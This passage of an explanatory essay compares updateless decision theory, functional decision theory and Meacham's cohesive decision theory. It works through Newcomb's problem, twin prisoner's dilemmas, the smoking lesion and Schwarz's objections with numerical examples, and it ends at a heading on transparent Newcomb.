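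If the designers of the algorithm in the die game already knew that the number was even, and gave the odd programs zero weight, the algorithm would accept the bet on "even" despite the gift. UDT1.1 keeps inputs from changing the weights, but it doesn't specify how much the designers should know when they set those weights.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is closely related to updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the theory was developed, and the funder Open Philanthropy. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the 2017 paper on the theory was meant to be updateless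 and to take no side between evidential and causal reasoning, but it explained the theory in causal terms because that seemed easier. Bensinger also quotes Soares's recollection that Dai declined to be a co-author partly because of the paper's focus on causal graphs, which Dai did not endorse. Soares recalls that Dai hoped instead for an approach that conditions on the output, as evidential theory does, using probabilities that cover logical uncertainty.

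### Dai's doubts and more recent statements

By September 2023, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and doubted that UDT was heading in the right direction at all. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), Dai suggested that MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. The post lists seven problems, most of which Dai considered wide open.

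They include indexical values, which are preferences about what happens to *me*, whoever I turn out to be. Before seeing her number, a person in the numbered copies case might be indifferent about which copy gets more money. Once she knows she is copy 1, she might be willing to take $10 from copy 2 to give herself $5. A UDT agent's preferences do not change this way. Its utility function applies to complete histories, so the agent can favor copy 1 from the start, but it cannot begin to favor copy 1 on learning that it *is* copy 1. Dai concedes that this "solves" the problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, which humans seem to have.

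Another of the problems concerns mixed populations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Random pairs play once without knowing who their opponent is, and 90% of the players are UDT agents who all reason alike. The rest are causal agents, who defect. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and if they defect they get 1, so they should cooperate. But the causal agents then average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Dai asks what this implies. It is at least awkward for anyone who recommends UDT because its followers end up richer, although if one UDT agent switched to defecting, all the others would, by assumption, switch too.

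Dai's algorithm has access to its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so it can treat the correlation between its choice and someone else's as a mathematical question. People don't have this kind of access to themselves, and Dai does not know how they should reason about these correlations.

Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers in the exchange with Open Philanthropy, has a more basic worry about an updateless agent's prior. He wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent belief states. At times he has thought updatelessness is doomed and that decision theorists need some other way to justify paying in counterfactual mugging.

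These doubts have not changed the basic statement of the theory much. As of January 2025, the wiki entry defined the optimal agent as the one with the best policy for mapping observations to actions, as estimated from its prior beliefs. It added that a UDT agent should behave as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make. In the entry's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under causal theory, she should let it go, since revenge would only leave her worse off. Under UDT, she should carry out the threat, provided that people rarely steal from those who carry out such threats. But Bob might decide, on similar grounds, to adopt a policy of stealing no matter what Alice threatens. Each would then want to settle on a policy first, and Dai counts such "commitment races" among the unsolved problems.

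*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 post, tries to make the family's recommendations easier to accept by treating them as separate from decision theory. It suggests that the difficult cases involve another consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self". This description fits the hitchhiker, who was once in the desert and wanted to be someone who would pay. It fits Dai's algorithm less naturally, because the algorithm may never have had an earlier self that held the prior without any input.

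## Translating one rule into the other

Meacham's rule and UDT1.1 both rank whole plans from a fixed standpoint and then choose the act that the best plan prescribes, so they may be the same theory. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, Sylvester Kollin wrote that the causal and evidential versions of cohesive theory are basically "updateless CDT" and "updateless EDT", meaning causal and evidential decision theory applied to whole plans and evaluated using the prior. Dai agreed that they seemed equivalent. Kollin also noted that the journal had received Meacham's paper in 2008, a year before Dai's post, so the two ideas probably arose independently.

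This falls short of equating cohesive theory with UDT. Dai added that UDT as first described was updateless, evidential *and logical*. When another commenter called cohesive theory "basically original UDT", someone objected in reply that cohesive theory lacks UDT's picture of the agent as an algorithm. Kollin had suggested that building a cohesive theory on Wolfgang Spohn's variant of causal theory could produce something close to functional decision theory.

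### The formulas side by side

The closest match for cohesive theory is UDT1.1, since the original UDT1 compares outputs for one input at a time. The two formulas are:

Cohesive theory: CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

| Role | Cohesive theory | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | strategy *CS*, from decision problems to acts | policy *f*, from inputs to outputs |
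| What might happen | possible world *wᵢ* | sequence *E* of execution histories, one per world program |
| How likely it is, given the plan | *ic(wᵢ : CS)* | *M(f, E)* |
| How good it is | initial utility *iu(wᵢ)* | *U(E)* |
| What the agent does | the act the best strategy assigns to her decision problem | the output *f\*(X)* |

Both formulas are incomplete in the third row. The colon in Meacham's formula can be filled in two ways, and Dai, as McAllister notes, never specified *M*. Whether the theories agree therefore depends partly on how one completes them.

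The correspondence in the second row is inexact, because only one of Meacham's worlds is actual, whereas *E* includes a history for every program on the algorithm's list. UDT also puts its prior weights in *U* instead of *M*. In the die game with the gift, if the plan is to decline the bet on both announcements, each of the six world programs can run in only one way, so UDT1.1 gives a single sequence *E* a probability of 1. The utility of that sequence, which includes the prior weights of 1/6, is 3 × 1/6 × 0 + 3 × 1/6 × 4 = 2. Cohesive theory also gives 2, but it uses the sixths as credences in six worlds, three worth 0 and three worth 4.

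We can move the weights across whenever the agent's utility is a weighted sum over programs:

EU(f) = Σᵢ Σₕ pᵢ · Mᵢ(f, h) · uᵢ(h)

Here *h* ranges over the possible histories of program *i*, and *Mᵢ(f, h)* is the probability that the program has history *h* if the algorithm implements *f*. If each pair of a program and a history counts as one of Meacham's worlds, that world's credence given the plan is *pᵢ · Mᵢ(f, h)* and its utility is *uᵢ(h)*. These credences add up to 1, and the result is Meacham's formula.

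This translation doesn't work if the agent's preferences about one program depend on what happens in another. For example, she might want somebody to survive in at least one program but not care how many others have survivors. We can still treat the whole sequence *E* as one world, but then her credences only express her uncertainty about how the programs run, not about which program is the real one.

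The two rules must recommend the same act if four conditions hold:

- The agents have the same prior.
- They have the same utilities.
- They use the same dependence relation, so that each plan makes each outcome equally likely on both theories.
- Their plans distinguish the same situations.

Every strategy then has a matching policy of equal value, so the best strategy matches the best policy. If several plans tie for best, the agents also need the same tie-breaker to choose matching ones. If there is no best plan, as with Eve and her apple, UDT1.1 has no *f\** to look up, while Meacham lets Eve choose a plan that is close enough.

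The third condition is stronger than it may seem, because the weights *pᵢ* are the same for every policy. A UDT agent therefore never treats her policy as evidence about which program is the real one. Conditional credences can vary with the strategy, so an evidential cohesive agent could treat her own strategy as evidence that she has a certain gene.

### What a plan takes as input

Policies respond to raw memories and observations, while strategies respond to credences, utilities and options. Suppose the agent's input determines all three, and write *d(X)* for the decision problem she faces when her input is *X*. Then for any strategy *CS*, the policy *f(X) = CS(d(X))* produces the same acts. A policy can also give different outputs for two inputs that lead to the same decision problem, which no strategy can do. So if the other three conditions hold, the best policy is worth at least as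 much as the best strategy, and possibly more.

In practice, strategies miss fewer distinctions than one might expect. Suppose the friend in the die game can say "even" in a high or a low voice. The voice gives no evidence about the die, but if the agent updates on everything she hears, she becomes certain which voice was used. Her credences after a high voice therefore differ from those after a low one, and a strategy can respond to the difference. If she later forgets the voice, a strategy can no longer respond to it, but neither can a policy, because the voice is no longer among her memories.

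Information about *who one is*, by contrast, may rule out no possible world. In the numbered copies case, each copy learns her number, and each gets $10 if they choose different letters. Both knew beforehand that one copy would see "1" and the other "2", so seeing "1" rules out no world. If credences concern only which world is actual, the copies still have the same credences after seeing their numbers. They also have the same options, and the same utilities because both value the total winnings. They therefore face the same decision problem, and every strategy assigns them the same letter and is worth $0. The best policy assigns them different letters and is worth $20.

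If each copy could toss a coin to choose her letter, they would choose different letters half the time and the plan would be worth 10. But the copies can't do this, and neither can the man hiding from Death.

A better remedy is to give the copies self-locating credences, that is, credences about one's own place in the world, such as "I am copy 1". Copy 1 is then certain that it is copy 1, and copy 2 is certain that it is not. They therefore face different decision problems, and a strategy can assign A to one and B to the other for the full 20. Meacham says only that credences range over "a space of possibilities", which allows self-locating credences but does not require them.

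Meacham represents an option as a proposition saying that the agent performs a certain act. That proposition could also include the copy's number, so that copy 1's options are "copy 1 chooses A" and "copy 1 chooses B". These differ from copy 2's options, so a strategy can treat the two copies differently. However, a copy who knows that these options are *hers* already has a belief about which copy she is.

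Self-locating credences don't replace the choice of a whole plan, though. The LessWrong post *CDT=EDT=UDT* tried to recover UDT's choices from agents who update and have the right credences about which situation they are in. One of its proposals combined causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption, which favors possibilities with more observers in the agent's situation.

In the comments, Dai gave a counterexample about a driver who will come to two identical exits and, at the second, won't remember the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she always takes the exit, she must be at the first one. If she drives on just this once, she will reach the second exit, take it as usual and get 0 instead of 1. So the causal theory lets her go on exiting, although she would get 2 by always driving on. Dai called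 this reasoning "obviously crazy". Both UDT and cohesive theory avoid it. She has the same input and faces the same decision problem at both exits, so every plan has her do the same thing at each, and the plan to drive on is worth more.

The post's other proposal, which combined evidential theory with the self-sampling assumption, did better. That assumption divides the probability of each possible journey equally among the exits the driver meets on it. Caspar Oesterheld explained in the comments that these shares add up to the journey's full probability, so her expected utility equals the plan's value in advance. Dai accepted that this coordinates agents who have made the same observation, but not agents who have made different ones, like the numbered copies. Dai thought UDT1 could probably coordinate some of these, while others seemed to need UDT1.1. The post now carries a correction, and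 its author no longer endorses the direction it advocated.

### A plan for every possible agent

A strategy that separates the copies also requires them to be the same agent. *CS* is the proposition that *the agent* follows the strategy, so if copy 2 is a different agent, copy 1's strategy settles only her own letter.

In a footnote, Meacham sketches a version that covers other people. He sees cohesive theory as a way for one person to coordinate her acts at different times, and suggests that one might want the acts of different people to be coordinated too. A global comprehensive strategy, *GCS*, pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is:

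GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

This version assumes an objective ur-prior, the same for every agent. The *oupᵢ* are the candidates for it, and *cr(oupᵢ)* is the deciding agent's current credence that *oupᵢ* is the right one. Meacham uses an objective ur-prior to avoid having to choose one person's prior for evaluating everybody's acts. But the utilities *u(wⱼ)* are still the deciding agent's current ones. She finds the global strategy that is best by those utilities and performs the act it assigns to her.

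Global theory can distinguish the numbered copies by listing them as two agents. Its best strategies are "A for copy 1, B for copy 2" and the reverse, both worth 20. UDT's shared code breaks this tie, but Meacham's rule has no tie-breaker. The copies may therefore follow different strategies, in which case they could both choose A and get nothing.

If the copies aren't given the numbers, both receive the same input in UDT, so no deterministic policy can make them choose differently. Global theory still assigns a letter to each copy, but neither copy knows which letter is hers.

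A more serious difference appears when the other player does not follow the theory. Suppose copy 1 plays against a stranger who chooses A 99% of the time, whatever anyone else does. A UDT policy fixes only the outputs of the algorithm and of whatever is logically tied to it, so it does not fix the stranger's choice. Choosing B is therefore worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.80, and choosing A is worth 0.20. A global strategy also specifies a choice for the stranger, and its value is calculated by supposing that the stranger follows it. "A for me, B for the stranger" is then worth 20, so the rule permits copy 1 to choose A, although she will almost certainly get nothing. The alcoholic in Meacham's bar had to assume that she would stick to her own plan, but here the agent also has to assume that everyone else will stick to it.

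### Selfish copies

In the numbered copies case, the copies wanted the same thing. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives an example where they don't. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but if that copy is also an egoist, she will take the 1 unit.

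To compare the theories, we can give both copies this choice, which creates a prisoner's dilemma with the options "keep" and "give". If both give, each gets 2 units, and if both keep, each gets 1. If only one keeps, she gets 3 and the other gets 0.

When the copies share utilities and care about the total, the outcome is worth 4 if both give, 3 if one gives and 2 if both keep. Under both global theory and UDT1.1, they should give.

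Now suppose that each copy follows global theory and cares only about the copy she now is. Copy 1's best global strategy is for her to keep and copy 2 to give, which is worth 3 to her. Copy 2's best strategy is the reverse. Each does her part in the strategy she prefers, so both keep and each gets 1. They agree about the prior and about how strategies affect outcomes, but each is following a strategy that the other isn't.

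This can't happen to two copies of a UDT1.1 algorithm, because they share one fixed utility function. If that function counts only copy 1's pleasure, the best policy is "keep" on input "1" and "give" on input "2". Copy 1 gets 3 and copy 2 willingly gets 0. Dai's post lists this as one way to build a selfish agent, by putting a detailed description of the agent into its utility function when it is created. Dai thinks this does not fit humans, who are not born with such descriptions in their brains. The post also describes a variant of UDT whose utility function changes with each observation, so that the agent stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Then the two copies would stop sharing a utility function once they saw their numbers, and both would keep.

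For a selfish agent whose utilities count "my pleasure, whichever copy I am", Meacham's worlds must include the agent's own place in them. The ur-prior does not include the number she has seen, so suppose it gives her an even chance of being either copy. Both copies giving is then worth 2, both keeping is worth 1, and a plan on which copy 1 keeps and copy 2 gives is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.50. She therefore gives, even though she already knows which copy she is.

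| Rule | Whose pleasure counts | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Units for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule | both copies', equally | gives | gives | 2 and 2 |
| Global theory | only that of the copy she now is | keeps | keeps | 1 and 1 |
| Global theory | "mine", judged before learning her number | gives | gives | 2 and 2 |
| UDT1.1 | only copy 1's | keeps | gives | 3 and 0 |

Before the copying, Dai's egoist would want to become another kind of agent, so that the copies would give. This doesn't count as a failure of Meacham's test of whether a rule would recommend itself, because he applies that test only to agents who expect their utilities to stay the same, and an egoist who comes to care about just one of the copies is not such an agent.

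## What a plan can influence: Newcomb's problem

Two agents with the same prior, utility function and list of possible plans can still choose differently in Newcomb's problem because they disagree about whether the contents of the opaque box vary with their plans. They can't see inside the box, so it hardly matters whether they update on what they see.

An outcome depends *evidentially* on an agent's plan if learning that she follows that plan rather than another would change her credence in the outcome. It depends *causally* on the plan if following the plan would help bring the outcome about. It depends *logically* on the plan if the outcome follows partly from what her algorithm returns, wherever and whenever something computes the same function. Meacham's rule has an evidential and a causal version, while Dai's algorithm uses logical dependence.

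### The evidential version takes one box

Suppose the agent's initial credence that the predictor will be right is 99%, whether her strategy is to take one box or both, and that the rest of her strategy makes no difference here. Meacham does not work out the values, but his formula then gives the familiar 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

Ordinary evidential theory reaches these figures less reliably. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski considers an evidential agent who learns from experience and knows her own choices at least as well as the predictor does. Once she knows what she is about to do, doing it gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she learns to take both boxes. The evidential cohesive agent keeps taking one box because she judges strategies by her initial credences, which don't include this self-knowledge.

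Schwarz mentions philosophers who hold that a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, even an agent who follows ordinary evidential decision theory takes both boxes. Their view need not affect the cohesive version, which uses the agent's credences from before she started deliberating.

### Two readings of the causal version

For the causal version, Meacham images the initial credences on *CS*, the proposition that the agent will act in accordance with the strategy. Taken literally, *CS* is about a set of acts, each with its own time. Imaging on it does not change anything that happened before those acts, including the prediction. On this reading, the causal cohesive agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, as an ordinary causal agent does.

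However, Meacham also describes the rule as prescribing the acts that the agent "would have bound herself to" if she could have. This suggests that she settles the plan at the initial time, so later events can depend on it. If the predictor examines her after that time, the values are 990,000 and 11,000 again, and she takes one box.

The two readings give the same result in Meacham's case of a predictor who acts before the agent is born. Meacham raises the case about causal agents who can bind themselves, but it also applies to cohesive theory if the agent's initial credences are the first she ever had. No plan she adopts then can change a prediction that already exists, so the causal version takes both boxes. Meacham's conclusion that his rules escape the argument from riches therefore holds for the evidential version, but it holds for the causal version only on the second reading, and only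 if the predictor waits until the agent has credences.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a similar case in a footnote to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The predictor looks at the agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one box at any later time would not affect the prediction, so causal theory recommends two. Cooper and colleagues add that one could adopt a standpoint before her birth and imagine her altering her own genes to make herself a one-boxer. The causal verdict therefore depends on the date of the standpoint. They avoid the issue by defining the best advance policy evidentially.

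### Why the 2023 table has the causal planner take one box

MacDermott and colleagues say that an "updateless" causal agent, who evaluates decision rules without conditioning on her observations, takes one box. They do not restrict this claim to late predictions, because of how they draw the problem.

In their graphs, each variable has a mechanism, which fixes how it responds to the other variables. The mechanism behind the agent's decision is her decision rule, and an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. An ordinary causal agent considers an intervention on the decision alone. This cuts the decision off from the rule, so the prediction stays as it was. The updateless causal agent calculates

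E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

where *D̃* is her decision rule and "do" marks an intervention that sets it to *d̃*. A change in the rule reaches her payoff through both her decision and the prediction, so she takes one box.

Whether the graph should have an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction depends on how the predictor works. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could in principle test the effects of such interventions by randomly assigning decision rules to people. If the experimenter assigns the rules before the predictor looks, the one-boxers will do better. But if the predictor has already read everyone's DNA, the rules make no difference to the boxes, and the two-boxers will earn $1,000 more on average. In the DNA case, we should draw the genes as a common cause of the rule and the prediction, and leave out the arrow between them. An agent following updateless causal theory then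 takes both boxes.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) is more explicit about this assumption. In its diagram, factors such as age, sex and education can influence both the agent's decision theory and the prediction. The diagram also has an arrow from the decision theory to the prediction, because the predictor might also measure things the theory could affect, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. There would be no reason to draw that arrow if the predictor used only factors like age, sex and education.

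MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories. They call a theory "functional" if it intervenes in a graph whose arrows can stand for logical as well as physical dependence.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal, updating | both | both | defect |
| Functional, updating | one box | both | cooperate |
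| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

The evidential version of cohesive theory belongs in the fourth row. The causal version fits the fifth row only if the agent settles the plan at the start and the prediction comes later. UDT is harder to place, because Dai meant it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues group its notion of dependence with functional theory's, in the last row.

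### When is "before" for an ur-prior?

If the initial credences are the agent's first ones, the initial time is presumably somewhere in her infancy. Meacham is uncomfortable with using her first credences, because there seems to be no reason to prefer them to her last. He finds an ur-prior more attractive. But an ur-prior has no date, because the agent may never have been without evidence, so nothing happens before or after it.

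One could stipulate that a plan settled at the ur-prior comes before everything else, including the agent's genes and any prediction made before her birth. The causal version would then take one box however early the predictor acted. Cooper and colleagues note that their evidential standard matches a causal one if the standpoint is early enough for all the dependence to be causal. But it is hard to say what does the causing, because an agent's resolution can affect a predictor through her brain or her behavior, and an ur-prior has neither.

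It seems more natural to combine the ur-prior with the literal reading. Each world in the ur-prior has its own history, the agent's acts have dates in that history, and imaging on an act changes only what comes after it. The plan then doesn't need a date, but the causal agent takes both boxes even when the predictor examines her the day before. So a causal theorist who wants her to take one box seems to need a standpoint with a date, the kind of standpoint that made Meacham uncomfortable.

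### A predictor who computes the same function

UDT avoids the problem of dates. Let the agent's algorithm be *S* and her input on facing the boxes be *X*. A world program for Newcomb's problem could have two steps:

1. Run *S* on *X*, and put the million in the opaque box if the result is "one box".
2. Run *S* on *X* again, and pay out whatever the result specifies.

A policy fixes the output of *S* on *X*, and so it fixes the result of both steps. This is true however much time passes between them, even if the first step ran before the agent was born. To make the predictor 99% accurate, we can give this program a weight of 0.99 and a program in which the predictor acts on the opposite result a weight of 0.01. Taking one box is then worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000.

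*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes the idea well in its account of functional decision theory, where the agent remembers that her decision function may also be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen". When she imagines the function returning a different output, she has to imagine the predictor's model returning it too. She can do this without believing that her choice changes the box's contents retroactively.

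UDT's choice does depend on the predictor's method, though. If the predictor can reconstruct the agent's reasoning from the agent's DNA and work out what *S* would return, UDT takes one box. But if she only knows that most people with a certain gene take one box, and fills the box for anyone who has it, no part of her procedure computes *S*. Some world programs contain the gene and the million, others contain neither, and their weights are the same for every policy. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one in each of these programs, so UDT takes both. The evidential cohesive agent still takes one box if she initially regards her strategy as good evidence about her genes.

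### Playing against a twin

The difference between causal and logical dependence is clearest when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code. *Decisions are not about changing the world* quotes the payoffs from the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. These are the same sums as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to the million being in the box.

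In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the shared code determines both players' policies, but neither player physically affects the other. When an updateless causal agent considers changing what the code produces in her own case, her twin's policy stays fixed, so she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the twin does. Evaluating a whole policy doesn't change this, because her policy does not cause her twin's.

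A functional agent considers what would happen if her code produced a different output everywhere it runs. She therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. A UDT agent does the same. The evidential cohesive agent also cooperates, because following a cooperative strategy gives her excellent evidence that her twin follows it too.

The causal cohesive agent might also cooperate if she existed before somebody copied her. If we take her to settle her plan at the start, both copies would inherit it, so its effects would include her twin's choice. If the twins merely came from the same factory, she would defect.

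### When a lesion affects the choice

Logical and evidential dependence are harder to separate. The usual test is the smoking lesion, where an agent following plain evidential theory seems to give up smoking even though it is harmless in this case. But Demski thinks evidential and causal agents do the same thing here. Garrabrant gives the usual reason, the tickle defense. An agent who has noticed her own craving already has the evidence about the lesion, so smoking gives her no more.

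A cohesive agent can't use what she has noticed when she evaluates strategies, but her strategy can respond to it. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that everyone with the lesion craves cigarettes, as do 20% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to anyone with a craving. If everyone smoked when they had a craving, 83% of smokers would have the lesion (0.5 ÷ 0.6). But if the lesion works only through the craving, *following that strategy* is no evidence of the lesion, because people without the lesion can follow it too. The chance of having the lesion is 50% whether the strategy is to smoke when craving or never to smoke. Smoking when craving gains 600 on average (0.6 × 1,000), so the evidential version, the causal version and UDT all recommend it.

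The result changes if the lesion affects the decision rule people use, as in one of the cases in *When to take one box, when to take two*. Suppose that avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000, that the lesion always causes cancer and that nothing else does. Initially, the agent's credence that she has the lesion is 80% conditional on a strategy of smoking and 20% conditional on a strategy of refraining. For the evidential version, smoking is worth 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 201,000 and refraining is worth 800,000, so she refrains. The causal version has her smoke, because her strategy cannot affect whether she was born with the lesion. UDT also has her smoke, because the lesion does not compute what *S* returns and the weights of the world programs do not change with her policy. If the lesion replaces *S* with a different algorithm, *S* has no influence in the programs that contain the lesion,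 and in the others it still gains 1,000 by smoking.

The paper sets out a path from this case to standard Newcomb through an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the prediction is the same for every participant. It asks where along the path a theory that disagrees with causal theory about Newcomb's problem begins to disagree. The evidential version already disagrees in the lesion case. It will usually take one box in the impersonal problem too, since one person's strategy is evidence of how people in general choose, and with these payoffs it favors one box if the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier given one-boxing than given two-boxing. UDT need not disagree until the last step, where the predictor models the particular agent, though it would already take one box in the impersonal problem if all the participants ran the same algorithm.

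### Causal routes to one box

Some causal theorists have tried to justify taking one box without appealing to logical dependence. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) does so with reflexive decision models. An ordinary model represents the agent's options and their possible effects, and a reflexive model adds her decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) as a cause of her act. We can then ask which decision situation would be best for her to be in. If the situation that leads her to take one box also leads the predictor to supply the million, a causal theorist can prefer that situation for its effects.

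Spohn applies the same model to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a large reward for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not one then drinks it. In *Dependency Equilibria*, he extends the approach to games, where players may treat their acts as depending on one another. He grants that dependency equilibria seem to assume an unintelligible causal structure, and he spends most of the paper trying to make causal sense of them.

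This could connect the two theories. Like cohesive theory, it can rely on ordinary causation, and like functional theory, it evaluates something that underlies both the act and the prediction. It is less clear that it works for a prediction made before the agent's birth, since her decision situation comes later than her DNA.

Another approach changes what the agent believes about herself. The predictor might simulate her to predict her choice, and she may not be able to tell whether she is the simulated agent or the real one. If she thinks the two equally likely, taking one box has a 0.5 chance of causing the predictor to supply the million and a 0.5 chance of losing her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that taking one box is therefore worth $499,500 more than taking both. The timing of the prediction doesn't matter, because the simulated agent chooses before the predictor fills the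 box.

Cooper and colleagues study how far this extends to cases without literal simulations. If other people's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act, there are always self-locating beliefs on which causal theory permits the best advance policy. If it varies in jumps, there may be no such beliefs. They also note that an agent who may be in a simulation influences the prediction if she is simulated and the real choice if she is not, whereas on Spohn's approach and functional theory she influences both at once.

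### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main technical objection is that the theory requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods, from which anything follows. If a mathematical function in fact returns "one box" for some input, then "it returns 'two boxes'" is mathematically false. Supposing that it returns "two boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. The agent would also need to stay certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it, so her credences would violate the laws of probability.

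He also asks whether the function's *other* outputs change under the supposition. If they can, the theory may recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing something else in a different kind of problem.

Dai's approach partly answers the first complaint. An agent still running its algorithm does not know what the algorithm will return, so it can assign probabilities conditional on each possible output without supposing anything it knows to be false. This helps only if the agent can assign those probabilities sensibly, and Dai left that problem of logical uncertainty open. MacDermott and colleagues concede a related problem for functional theory. An experimenter could randomize acts, or even decision rules, but nobody knows, even in principle, how to find out by experiment what would follow from a logical intervention. They think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate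 substitute, because it needs only observed correlations.

Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the *kind of agent* who chooses a certain act. Other possible agents do choose that act, so the supposition isn't impossible. Meacham's *CS* does something close to this. Neither version of cohesive theory needs impossible suppositions, but neither fully agrees with UDT about what a plan can influence. The evidential version treats a lesion that affects people's decision rules like a predictor, and the causal version may treat a twin's choice like a stranger's.

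In Schwarz's most striking example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. He would prefer a miserable existence to none, and if the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So, according to the theory, he should have children.

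Schwarz gives no numbers, but suppose the son values a childless life at 10, a miserable life with children at 2 and nonexistence at 0, and that father and son choose alike 90% of the time. The policy of having children is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the policy of not having them is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Among sons who exist to make the choice, those who don't have children get 10 and those who do get 2.

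A commenter replied that if fathers and sons were certain to choose alike, the case would be impossible. Each father would have had children only because his own father had faced the same choice, so the chain could never start. If they were only likely to choose alike, functional agents would be more likely to exist and so would still do better. Schwarz answered that he had always meant the uncertain version, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which functional agents do better in it. They seem to disagree because only the commenter counts the sons who are never born.

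Cohesive theory does not always avoid the problem in Procreation. On the literal reading, the causal version recommends against having children, because a son's act does not affect his father's. The evidential version also recommends against it if the son's initial credences already assume that he exists. If they come from an ur-prior that leaves his existence open, the evidential version gives the same values as above, 1.8 and 1.

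### Algorithms and bodies

Garrabrant thinks functional decision theory is mainly about whether an agent should think "I am an algorithm" or "I am a physical object". An algorithm can run in two places at once, so an agent who thinks of herself as one can say she also chooses for her twin and for the predictor's model. MacDermott and colleagues doubt that this matters to an evidential agent. Her decision is evidence about what agents like her decide elsewhere, however she thinks of herself.

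The question came up again in online discussions in 2025 and 2026. Skeptics point out that someone who thinks of herself as a physical object can still cooperate with an exact copy, by asking what to expect if her brain goes through the process of deciding to cooperate. They think algorithms may be only abstractions that people use to describe physical processes. Defenders of the algorithmic picture reply that it could at least define "the consequences of my doing *X*" exactly, as whatever follows logically from "*S* outputs *X*". They see no comparable definition for a physical agent, who could never know every detail of her own body. But the algorithmic definition is of little use to humans, who don't know their own source code either.

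*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, argues that both sides have been avoiding the real issue. Everyone can agree that an agent benefits from becoming a functional agent before a predictor examines it, but that does not explain why an agent that never had the chance, such as an AI that meets the predictor as soon as it is created, should act as though it had. The post suggests three ways to make sense of acting this way. The agent's policy may take effect in other branches of reality, its choice may somehow make the reality it sees impossible, or the agent may be the abstract computation that the predictor consults. The post calls something along these lines plausible but argues that defenders should say openly that they are making metaphysical claims. Dai replied that the original UDT post had done so by describing a program that has preferences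 about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures.

The algorithmic picture doesn't settle how similar two programs must be before the output of one bears on the output of the other. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that, without an answer, an agent following functional decision theory can reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself. In the MIRI exchange, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how to estimate the number of extra votes that come with one's own vote in an election. Demski gave the evidential answer, which is to look at how strongly one's decision correlates with other people's.

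A comment under the exchange gives a simple model. There are ten voters, including the agent, and two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing the first candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and the agent initially thinks these equally likely. If she votes for the first candidate, her credence in the 60% hypothesis rises to 0.6, and she expects 9 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 4.68 of the others to do the same. If she votes for the second, she expects 4.32 of the others to vote for the first. Compared with voting for the second candidate, her vote for the first is therefore evidence of 0.36 more votes for the first from the others. It does not cause any extra votes, and it has no logical effect on the others' votes unless some of them decide by the same algorithm. Demski adds that such correlations usually become much stronger if one "forgets" some of what one knows,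 so an evidential agent who judges her strategy by an ur-prior may give them far more weight than one who uses her current credences.

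## Which beliefs judge the plan: transparent Newcomb

When both boxes are transparent, an agent's choice depends on which beliefs she uses to judge her plan. She takes both boxes if those beliefs include having seen the million, but only one if she judges the plan as though she had not yet looked.

### The verdict with the million in view

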